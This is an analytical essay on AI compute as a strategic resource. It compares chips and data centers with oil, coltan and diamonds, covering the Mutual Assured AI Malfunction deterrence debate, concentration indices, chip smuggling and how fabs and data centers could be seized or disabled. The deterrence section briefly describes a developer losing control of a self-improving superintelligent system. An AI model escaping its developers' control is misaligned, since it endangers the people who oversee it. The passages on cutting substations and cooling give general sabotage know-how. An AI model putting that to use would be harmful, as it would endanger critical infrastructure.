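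Yacoubian and Zabin compare the supply of oil and compute in *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They write that compute has no "single geographic capture point". It depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers. Nobody can therefore dominate it with a traditional embargo, though whoever holds a chokepoint has limited leverage. An invader who captured the data centers would still not control the chip supply.

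Shortly before strikes hit data centers in the Gulf, Yacoubian and Zabin warned that Iran and its allies could attack the region's data centers, their power supply and the undersea cables that connect them. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi oil-processing plants disrupted nearly half of the country's production. Data centers concentrated in the same region are vulnerable in the same way.

Leicht also concedes that seizure might benefit a host country during a serious conflict between the United States and China, when it could keep the American chips on its territory and change sides. He estimates that the UAE could keep about two million H100-equivalents, a measure based on an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and thinks that many could matter at a critical moment. He considers such a move "strategic suicide" in ordinary times, because the host would lose its supplier. The skeptics' argument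 is thus strongest over several years, as the seized chips age, and weaker in a crisis that lasts months, when a government might want only a stock of working chips.

### Destroying compute to stop a rival

The idea of attacking compute to stop AI development predates the debate about deterrence. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* for an international ban on developing the most advanced AI. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts, he wrote that the countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it.

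Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned the threat into a theory of deterrence between great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that any state that tries to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning behind it:

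1. A state that alone has superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals can't trust a promise that it will use this power peacefully, so they will treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. A small lead could grow suddenly. If AI systems take over AI research entirely, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", progress might become too fast for anyone else to catch up. The developer might also lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies too.
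4. Rivals are able to stop the project. Leading AI systems need data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the chip supply chain for months or years.
5. Protecting a project against all this would take time and money away from research. A state that expects sabotage therefore has reason not to race for dominance.

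Only the fourth step concerns the physical properties of compute, but the threat would not be credible without it. A rival that could not run a data center could still cut its power or corrupt its software, much as the militants at Panguna stopped the mine.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, however, the rival strikes before the dangerous system exists, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and become more severe if the project continued. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks possible attacks from least to most severe: hacking, covert damage to cables and power connections, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja want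 governments to discuss in advance what would trigger each response, and eventually to verify each other's AI projects, so that nobody starts with one of the more severe attacks.

### Whether the threat would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing its project. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up the project as it would from the sabotage, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push the state toward less dangerous research methods and make it spend money on protection, and that if it continued anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They may be right, but if the state continues, deterrence has already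 failed and an attack on the data centers has become more likely.

Others doubt that rivals would know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will struggle to observe each other's progress as well as the theory requires. A government with poor information might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis adds that AI systems working alone might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years, and that poor visibility is dangerous in any AI race, with or without MAIM. The second answer is only partly satisfactory, because a policy of striking at the right moment depends on good information more than most policies do.

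Critics also complain that no event would justify an attack as clearly as a missile launch does in nuclear strategy. A state could add chips a few at a time without crossing an obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

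The premise that one country could gain a decisive lead is also questionable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, though Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a short lead into a permanent one. In his later review of the debate, Delaney adds that superintelligence might not defeat nuclear deterrence. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave enough for retaliation. A country confident that its deterrent would survive would have less reason to bomb data centers.

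A country that trails in AI might also steal a rival's model weights instead of attacking its machines. Delaney thinks this could keep the gap between them small enough to make sabotage unnecessary. But he notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has less compute to run them on.

The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether to protect data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain as a threat, and the situation would be very unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want to deter conflict by making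 the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Partial protection may be the most dangerous condition, because it could block mild sabotage while leaving data centers exposed to bombs.

Delaney roughly estimates the odds for the case where the United States leads and China reacts. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that deterrence works as its proponents predict.

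The same numbers imply about a 42 percent chance that China carries out such attacks, and about a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States doesn't back down. These are one analyst's guesses. They aren't chances of war, since a series of cyberattacks could cause the delay. They show that someone can doubt that MAIM would bring stability and still think attacks on compute are quite likely.

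### The properties behind the disagreements

IAPS and Villasenor disagree about substitutability, or how far better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. The argument over whether compute is like oil or like any other manufactured good is about territorial fixity. Both sides of that argument accept that a few companies in a few places make the best chips, but they disagree about whether an invader who controlled those places would also be able to make the chips.

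CSIS's finding that there is no single capture point is about concentration, which depends on which part of the supply chain one counts. Chip production is extremely concentrated, while the whole chain runs through several countries. Leicht's doubts about AI oil states rest largely on storability. Oil can stay in the ground for decades, but chips lose value within years, so their owner keeps needing the supplier.

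The skeptics and those who fear sabotage both expect a captor to get little use out of compute, but they disagree about what this low lootability implies. The skeptics think it removes the main motive for war. Hendrycks and his coauthors see another motive that doesn't depend on using the compute. Its strength depends on conversion into military power, specifically on whether a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage before others had time to respond.

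## Point and diffuse sources

IAPS considers AI chip production more concentrated than oil production, while CSIS stresses that nobody could capture all compute in one place. Both can be right, because IAPS counts producers and CSIS looks at the whole supply chain. Whether concentration makes war more likely is a separate question, and most research on it is about rebels.

### Le Billon's four types

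In *The Political Ecology of War*, Le Billon (2001) connected the location of resources with the strategies of armed groups, which often organize their territory around mining areas and trade routes. He classifies resources as point or diffuse, and as near to or far from the center of power, with each combination favoring a different kind of conflict. Point resources usually require expensive equipment and few workers, while diffuse ones can employ many people. Le Billon measures distance politically as well as in kilometers, so a region whose people the government excludes counts as far away.

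| | Near the center of power | Far from the center of power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Point** | Coup or struggle for control of the state (Republic of the Congo, oil) | Secession (Aceh in Indonesia, gas) |
| **Diffuse** | Peasant or mass rebellion (Chiapas in Mexico, cropland) | Warlordism (Liberia, timber and diamonds) |

During the Congo's 1997 war over the capital and oil revenue, people called looting the city "taking a share in Nkossa", after an offshore oil field.

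Aceh had been an independent sultanate until the Dutch conquered it in the late nineteenth century, so separatism there is older than the gas industry. But the Aceh Freedom Movement formed around the time companies began exploiting major gas reserves in the early 1970s. In its 1976 declaration of independence, the movement complained that $15 billion a year went to "Javanese neo-colonialists".

The Zapatistas of Chiapas rebelled over the dispossession and neglect of indigenous communities. They used limited violence to strengthen their bargaining position and didn't try to take over a source of income. In Liberia, Charles Taylor first tried to capture the capital in 1989. When international troops stopped him, he ruled much of the countryside instead and drew income from timber, rubber and a port that exported iron ore.

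Point resources are easier to defend than diffuse ones. A few hundred soldiers can guard an industrial mine, but keeping diggers away from alluvial diamonds means patrolling every riverbank. Whoever holds the mine can also collect most of its revenue, because one company digs the ore and ships it out by one road or railway. But that company and its buyers usually want a recognized government's permission, so rebels who can't tap a point resource directly have reason to take over the state or found a new one.

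Diffuse resources need many workers, and an armed group can't coerce them all for long. Le Billon expects groups in this position to behave more like protectors than plunderers, even if they offer only the kind of protection a mafia does. The FARC guerrillas in Colombia, for example, protected peasants' land and guaranteed minimum prices for coca and other crops.

He presents the four types as tendencies, and some cases are hard to sort. Chiapas borders Guatemala, and its indigenous communities had little political power, so by his own definition it could equally count as far from the center. An analyst who knows how a conflict turned out can easily choose the type that matches the outcome.

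Nearly all of his cases are civil wars, but he also lists Iraq's invasion of Kuwait under point resources near the center of power. The same reasoning applies to an invading army as to coup plotters. Kuwait is small and its oil fields lie close to its capital, so an invader who took the country also got the oil.

Oil fields and industrial mines are point resources, but their distance from the center of power varies. Le Billon counts the Republic of the Congo's oil as near and the oil of Angola's Cabinda enclave as far. Alluvial diamonds are diffuse and usually far. He reports that armed conflict affected about two-thirds of the poor countries that produce alluvial diamonds, but that figure should be compared with the rate among poor countries without diamonds, many of which also had wars.

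A river basin has features of both point and diffuse sources. Rain falls over the whole basin, and farmers draw water at thousands of places, but a dam gathers much of the flow at one spot. Compute is also concentrated at some stages and dispersed at others, so its concentration has to be measured at each stage.

### From lithography machines to data centers

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. TSMC had about 90 percent of leading-edge processor production on the 2025 estimate, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that it still makes almost every leading AI chip. Market share measures concentration by company, but an attacker would target a location. Losing ASML's Dutch factory would stop deliveries of new machines, but those already installed in fabs elsewhere could keep working for a time. Losing TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would stop most production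 of the chips themselves, although the company now also makes some in Arizona.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory is less concentrated, coming mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, but advanced packaging again depends heavily on TSMC. Spare memory can't make up for missing processors, so the scarcest input limits total output. American officials also take limited capacity into account when they control exports. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China must show that the sales won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

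Chip design looks less concentrated than it did in 2025, partly because the measure is different. The estimate that Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market was based on chip sales, and IAPS notes that Google rents out its own chips instead of selling them. When Stanford HAI counted all AI computing capacity, Nvidia's share was just over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. But having more designers does little to spread the risk of an attack if they all rely on TSMC's fabs.

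The newest figures for capacity by country come from customs and production records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 2025 estimates of 75 and 15 percent covered only known large computing clusters, so the lower figures don't show a decline. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, shows the American share of new compute rising from 60–63 percent in 2022–2024 to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

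The figures for China are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats China's total in the cluster data as a lower bound, since researchers can verify only some of the country's systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

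Single data centers hold far smaller shares. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. That is about 8 percent of the power capacity of the 99 sites Epoch now covers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the 86 sites it then covered at 44 percent of the world's AI compute. These figures suggest that Colossus 2 has about 3 or 4 percent of the world total. The next four largest sites are also in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly one-eighteenth as many as Colossus 2.

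### Putting a number on concentration

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of all the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one holder has everything and close to 0 if many holders have tiny shares. It also equals the probability that two units picked at random, such as two chips, belong to the same holder. For AI capacity by country in 2025, the calculation is:

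0.75² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 ≈ 0.59

This calculation counts the European Union as one country and leaves out the remaining 5 percent, which could add at most 0.0025 to the index. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same concentration, here about 1.7.

With the newer shares of 72 and 10 percent, the index is between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on how other countries divide the remaining 18 percent.

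Crude oil is far less concentrated by country. In 2023 the United States produced roughly 16 percent of the world's crude, and Russia and Saudi Arabia roughly 12 percent each. Their squared shares add up to about 0.054. No other country produced much more than 6 percent, and adding the others brings the index to about 0.07.

| What is counted | Index | Equal holders with the same concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
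| Makers of extreme ultraviolet machines | 1 | 1 |
| Makers of leading-edge processors, 2025 | 0.81–0.82 | 1.2 |
| AI capacity by country, 2025 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| AI compute by country, supplied since 2022 | 0.53–0.56 | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | at least 0.10 | at most 10 |
| Crude oil production by country, 2023 | about 0.07 | about 14 |
| AI compute by site, late 2026 | below 0.04 | more than 25 |

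The owners row uses an Epoch AI estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The index would be 0.10 if their shares were equal, and higher otherwise. The sites row gives an upper bound, because the index can never exceed the largest share, which is Colossus 2's 3 or 4 percent.

By country, compute is about eight times as concentrated as crude oil. That doesn't make it more likely to cause a war, because the index doesn't reflect who the largest holder is. It would still be 0.59 if Kuwait had the 75 percent. An invader could overrun Kuwait, as Iraq did, but no country could expect to occupy the United States for its data centers. A resource held mostly by one strong country may be less likely to be seized than a less concentrated one held partly by several weak countries.

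Squaring the shares makes the index insensitive to the second-largest holder, whose position matters a great deal in a rivalry. China also rents compute abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that machines rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Counting these machines as China's would raise its share of the world total from about 10 to about 12.5 percent, but would change the index by less than 0.01.

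This kind of access can end even if the chips stay where they are. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies the computing power of more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule consistently.

National shares also don't measure how many targets an attacker would have to hit. The 2019 strikes on two Saudi plants disrupted around 6 percent of the world's oil production. Destroying the Colossus 2 data center alone would not remove the same share of AI compute. By this measure, oil processing is more of a point resource than data centers are, even though oil production is spread over more countries.

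### Training across several sites

The number of sites matters less if a company can train a leading model only at the biggest one. Training requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging results, which is easiest inside a single data center. But a company can split the work by giving each site a full copy of the model and different training data. Each site calculates how its copy's weights should change. The sites then share these changes, average them, and apply the average to every copy.

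The main difficulty in training a model across several sites is the amount of data they exchange. If the adjustment to each weight takes two bytes, each site has to send about two terabytes per exchange for a model with a trillion weights. That takes 16 seconds over a connection that carries one terabit per second, and the chips may sit idle for much of that time. Companies can install more fiber, compress the adjustments, or exchange them less often, although the last option can make training less effective.

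Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on chips in several data centers. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the infrastructure vendor Introl, repeats a more ambitious claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities across 1,243 miles achieves 98 percent of a single data center's efficiency. That figure alone doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model this way.

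Spreading the work across several sites makes it harder for an attacker to stop. If an attacker destroys one site, the others still have the model and can continue more slowly. But the sites depend on the cables between them, and each additional copy of the weights is another that thieves could steal.

A country could also replace some of its losses with chips that its leading AI companies weren't using. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to those companies, though it expects their share could become much larger within a few years. That would leave less spare capacity.

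### What would change the verdict

Compute is a point resource at the fabs that make the chips and a more diffuse one at the data centers that run them. The fabs fit Le Billon's definition well because they are expensive, compact and few. American data centers are also expensive, but there are so many that an attacker couldn't stop the country's AI work by hitting one.

The most useful measure for fabs is the share of leading chips made in Taiwan, whichever company makes them. If that share fell to a third and fabs elsewhere could operate without Taiwanese parts and staff, losing the island's fabs would cause a severe shortage but would no longer stop most production. TSMC could still have 90 percent of the market at that point if it had built enough of its fabs abroad.

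Data centers would become point resources if one site held, say, a quarter of a country's capacity, or if new training methods worked only within a single site. Current construction plans suggest that the largest site's share of world capacity won't grow. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of future records, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. World capacity would roughly triple over the same period at its present growth rate. The largest site's share would grow if recent trends continued, because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the capacity of newly sold chips doubles about every nine.

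National shares of compute could change quickly because most AI chips are new. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of all compute ever sold was sold in the past year. A country that bought heavily for two years could therefore gain a large share, whereas a country without oil deposits can't gain a large share of the world's oil this way. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, nevertheless assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 percent to only about 15 percent by 2031.

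If the United States and China each had 40 percent of AI compute, the index would fall to between 0.32 and 0.36. The United States would have less power to deny China compute, but China would be closer to gaining the kind of lead that Hendrycks and his coauthors expect a rival to sabotage. The risk of attack could therefore rise even though the index fell.

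## Lootability: what can be taken and used

An army that captured TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would gain most of the world's advanced chip production only if it could keep the fabs running. Researchers developed the idea of lootability to study rebels who need money, so they usually count a resource as usable if someone will buy it. A state that seized compute would more likely want to run it, which is harder than selling it.

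### What makes a resource lootable

In Le Billon's account, a resource is easier to loot if people can extract it with little machinery, money or labor, and if it's worth enough for its weight that a small load pays for the journey. Looters also benefit when deposits are scattered across rough country near a border, and when many small businesses work them, since these are vulnerable to protection rackets. Looting is easier still when the resource is hard to trace. Officials had so much trouble identifying where rough diamonds came from that the trade needed major reforms before sanctions on rebel diamonds could work properly.

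An illegal resource such as narcotics gives rebels an advantage, because a government that deals in it risks losing its foreign support, while a legal resource favors the government, because buyers pay a recognized seller more. But a ban matters only where somebody enforces it. Le Billon classes uranium as hard to loot because it normally comes from tightly controlled industrial mines, but he notes that UN experts found people digging it by hand at a site in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that nobody controlled.

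Ross proposed a simpler scheme in 2003, based on whether a resource is lootable, obstructable and legal. He calls a resource lootable if individuals or small unskilled teams can extract and carry it, and obstructable if a few people with few weapons can block its transport. Oil from a remote inland field is hard to loot but easy to obstruct, because it leaves through a long pipeline. Gemstones are the reverse, since a smuggler can carry them out by almost any route.

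Le Billon separately rates three ways for rebels to profit from a resource: producing it, stealing it, and extorting money from its producers.

| Resource | Production | Theft | Extortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcotics, alluvial gems | High | High | High |
| Timber | Medium | Medium | High |
| Farm goods | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Onshore oil | Low | Medium | High |
| Kimberlite diamonds | Low | Medium | Medium |
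| Deep-mined minerals, water dams | Low | Low | Medium |
| Offshore oil | Low | Low | Low |

In every row, extortion is at least as easy as theft, and theft is at least as easy as production. Rebels can threaten a dam, for instance, but they can't carry off the river or easily run the dam. An army with its own engineers would score higher on production.

### Wars that last longer, and wars that end sooner

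If lootable resources pay for rebellions, wars in which rebels have them should last longer. In *Why Some Civil Wars Last Longer*, Fearon (2004) examined 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and found 17 in which rebels relied heavily on contraband such as cocaine, opium or gems. He estimated a median length of 28.1 years for those wars and 6.0 years for the rest. Ten of the 17 were still going on, so the estimate depends partly on a statistical model of how long they would continue.

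The difference shrinks to a factor of about 2.6 when Fearon accounts for four other features of the wars, such as whether they grew out of a coup. He calls the evidence tentative because it's hard to find out how much of a rebel group's income comes from contraband. He also suggests that any group that survives long enough may end up in the drug trade, in which case long wars would cause contraband income as well as result from it.

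In Le Billon's summary of Ross's thirteen case studies from the 1990s, rebels' access to resource wealth lengthened eight wars and shortened two, in which regional powers intervened. It had mixed effects in two more, where rebel groups defected to the government, partly to keep their income. In later statistical work, Ross found that contraband was the only measure of resource wealth with a robust link to the length of civil wars.

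In 2005, however, Macartan Humphreys reported that wars were shorter in countries that produced oil or diamonds. He found that resources made military victory easier, but not that they helped the two sides negotiate. His result and Fearon's can both be true, because Fearon counted wars in which rebels funded themselves with contraband, while Humphreys measured national production, much of which pays for the government's army. Le Billon similarly argues that resources prolong a war when the weaker side can access them and shorten it when only the stronger side can.

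Diamonds fit this explanation less well because rebels often control them. Le Billon found that governments defeat diamond-funded rebels more easily than other rebels, and suggests that diamond income weakens a rebel organization from within. In a study of 153 civil wars, Regan and Aydin found that opium production prolonged fighting but gemstones didn't. Because stones are easy to hide, commanders may keep them for themselves instead of using them to fund the war.

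Armed groups that live off a resource also have a reason not to fight over it. In Angola's Cuango Valley, UNITA rebels and army officers reportedly agreed to mine diamonds on opposite banks of the river. *Natural resource wars in the shadow of the future* (Hinkkainen Elliott and Kreutz, 2019) argues that such arrangements arise because fighting drives away workers and damages production, so groups that expect a long war prefer to share the income. When they expect the war to end soon, they fight for the resource because it will strengthen their position in a settlement.

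To test this, Hinkkainen Elliott and Kreutz divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers wide and mapped the battles of its civil wars from 1989 to 2008. Fighting was mainly away from resources when there were no peace talks, and moved toward resources during talks. But talks are an imperfect sign of what commanders expected, since fighting ended in 44 percent of the cases with talks and 31 percent of those without.

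A state that wants a working fab has more reason to avoid fighting than a rebel who wants a diamond field, because fighting would damage the fab far more. That reason disappears if the state only wants to keep the fab from a rival.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Armed groups can tax a mineral more easily when people cannot hide what they dig. Around 2000, a surge in world demand for coltan made the mines of eastern Congo much more valuable. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, found that armed groups responded by settling at the mines, where they set up illegal customs posts and offered protection. Coltan is bulky, so a guard on the road can see each load and tax it.

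By contrast, a similar rise in demand for gold led the armed groups to settle in the villages where miners spent their earnings, because miners could hide gold from a guard but had to spend the money somewhere. The groups brought in mining permits, taxes and a rough administration. Economists call such groups "stationary bandits" because they stay and tax people regularly instead of robbing them once. Sánchez de la Sierra found that these groups, whether militias or units of the Congolese army, made people better off.

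*On the origin of states* (2015), an earlier version of the study, draws on village histories that survey teams collected in 380 areas, which is unusually detailed evidence for a war zone. Institutions alone don't easily explain the result, because the armed groups operated in the same region under the same weak government, yet taxed the two minerals in different places.

This restraint depends on the group expecting to stay. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues studied villages that armed groups taxed regularly until an international military operation made this permanently impossible. The groups then returned and violently plundered the villages. Driving out a stationary bandit without protecting the people it taxed can therefore leave them worse off.

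The rebel group M23 has taxed coltan on a larger scale. UN experts say Rwanda backs the group, which Rwanda denies. In spring 2024, M23 captured Rubaya, where miners working largely by hand produce about 15 percent of the world's coltan. Later that year, the UN experts estimated that M23 was collecting at least $800,000 a month from the trade and that at least 150 tonnes of coltan had crossed illegally into Rwanda. M23 needed no mining expertise because the miners kept working and traders kept buying what they produced.

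### What a kilogram is worth

Resources can differ in value per unit of weight by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The table uses round prices typical of late 2025. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its data-center products, so the two compute prices are market estimates.

| Item | Price and weight | Calculation | Dollars per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude oil | $65 for a barrel of 136 kg | 65 ÷ 136 | 0.48 |
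| Coltan, 30 percent tantalum oxide | $170 per kg of oxide | 170 × 0.30 | 51 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 AI chips | $3 million, 1,360 kg | 3,000,000 ÷ 1,360 | 2,200 |
| Nvidia H100 card | $25,000, 1.2 kg | 25,000 ÷ 1.2 | 21,000 |
| Gold | $4,000 per troy ounce of 31.1 g | 4,000 ÷ 0.0311 | 129,000 |

These prices change quickly, but any one of them could double or halve without changing their order. An H100 card is worth about 400 times as much per kilogram as coltan and about a sixth as much as gold. Sixteen cards cost $400,000 and weigh 19 kilograms, less than a typical checked suitcase. In Le Billon's list, narcotics sold for $5,000 to $6,000 a kilogram in producing countries in the 1990s, which is about half the value of an H100 card per kilogram after adjusting for inflation.

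A complete rack is worth much less for its weight than the chips alone because it includes cooling equipment, cables and a steel frame. Nvidia designed the rack's 72 chips to work together, so a thief who pulled out a few would lose part of what made them valuable. As companies buy more of their chips in complete racks, chips become somewhat harder to loot.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling provides the best evidence that people can use AI chips without the manufacturer's consent. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be worth roughly $16 billion at the price in the table. The dollar figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because Epoch AI's figure converts several kinds of chip into one unit.

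In December 2025, American prosecutors said a network had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and the paperwork misdescribed the goods. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty. On the day of the announcement, President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. A decision in Washington could thus turn contraband into a legal export overnight, although no government could change a chip's weight or price that quickly.

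Smuggled AI chips remain usable because their owners can run them with widely available software and get them repaired. Nvidia refuses to service chips that reach China illegally, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen specialized in such repairs, and that one of them fixed up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month.

But smugglers generally buy their chips from dealers. An army that took them by force would face a different problem, because it would want thousands at once. Suppose it emptied a data center of 100,000 chips in GB200 racks:

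100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,390 racks

1,390 × 1.36 tonnes ≈ 1,900 tonnes

About 100 large trucks could carry that weight. But each rack draws around 120 kilowatts, so the army would need a site at home with about 170 megawatts of power and suitable cooling. An invader could use the chips within months if it had already built such a site, but might otherwise wait years. Captured chips are therefore most useful to a country that has plenty of electricity and empty data centers but can't buy enough chips.

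Some American lawmakers want chips to reveal where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced AI chips. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that other devices can't copy. The server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

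maximum distance ≈ 200 km × (round-trip delay in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server, it must be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. Delays along the route can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a Singaporean company was still in the region, though it would take several servers to tell Singapore from a neighboring country.

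A chip kept offline can't respond to a location check, so the seller learns that it may be missing but not where it went. The check also doesn't stop a stolen chip from working. A remote off switch could, but foreign customers would have to trust the United States never to use it against them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips have kill switches or secret means of access. A remote off switch would make chips less useful to thieves but also give other countries another reason to make their own chips.

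### Why a captured fab would probably stop

A fab depends on deliveries and advice from several countries. It needs very pure gases, replacement parts for hundreds of machines, and light-sensitive chemicals, many of which come from Japan. Engineers from the toolmakers help maintain the machines, and their colleagues abroad analyze faults. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories "not operable" because they rely on connections with Europe, Japan and the United States. The dependence he described is real, though he also had an interest in discouraging an attack.

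Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC have ways to remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines if China invades Taiwan. Nobody outside the companies knows how long a shutdown would last if skilled engineers had physical access to the machines.

Two Chinese memory-chip makers fared differently after losing foreign support. In October 2018 the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, which had built a new factory and was close to mass production. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, Jinhua's Taiwanese partner suspended its work, and within months the factory had nearly stopped operating. Yangtze Memory lost much of its American support under new export rules in October 2022, but it kept producing chips and later sold more advanced ones.

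Yangtze Memory had an experienced workforce and running production lines, while Jinhua still depended on outsiders to get started. A captured TSMC fab would also have running lines, but the invader would need its engineers to stay and cooperate. Both Chinese companies operated in peacetime, and their own government helped them find parts. Yangtze Memory's case shows that an established fab can survive losing some foreign support, but it doesn't show that an occupier could run one without its staff.

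Stopping a fab is much easier than taking and using one. In June 2019 the power failed for about 13 minutes at the flash-memory factories that Toshiba's memory business and Western Digital shared in Yokkaichi, Japan. Production took weeks to return to normal, and Western Digital estimated that it lost about six exabytes of memory, enough for six million one-terabyte drives. In Le Billon's terms, a fab most resembles a deep mine, which rebels can neither work nor steal from but can threaten. A brief interruption does more damage at a fab, because a power failure may ruin half-finished wafers but leaves ore safely in the ground.

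### Running someone else's data center

A captured data center would be easier to use than a captured fab, because its chips are already finished. The operator could cut off remote access, erase the stored data, and delete the software that assigns work to the machines. Trained engineers with physical access could probably install other software on most of the equipment, but they might need weeks or months to make thousands of chips work together again.

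Parts would then become a constraint. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of them. At that rate, the number of such faults in a year would equal about 9 percent of the chips:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

Restarting a chip fixes some faults, so fewer than 9 percent would need replacing. A captor could also repair some machines with parts from others, and would lose capacity gradually.

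Electricity is the more immediate weakness. A large AI data center uses as much power as a city, usually supplied through a few substations, and large replacement transformers can take years to arrive. Backup generators, where a site has them, run only as long as someone delivers fuel. The retreating side, or a few saboteurs, could therefore disable the substations and leave the captor with working chips but no power to run them. An attack on the cooling system would have much the same effect.

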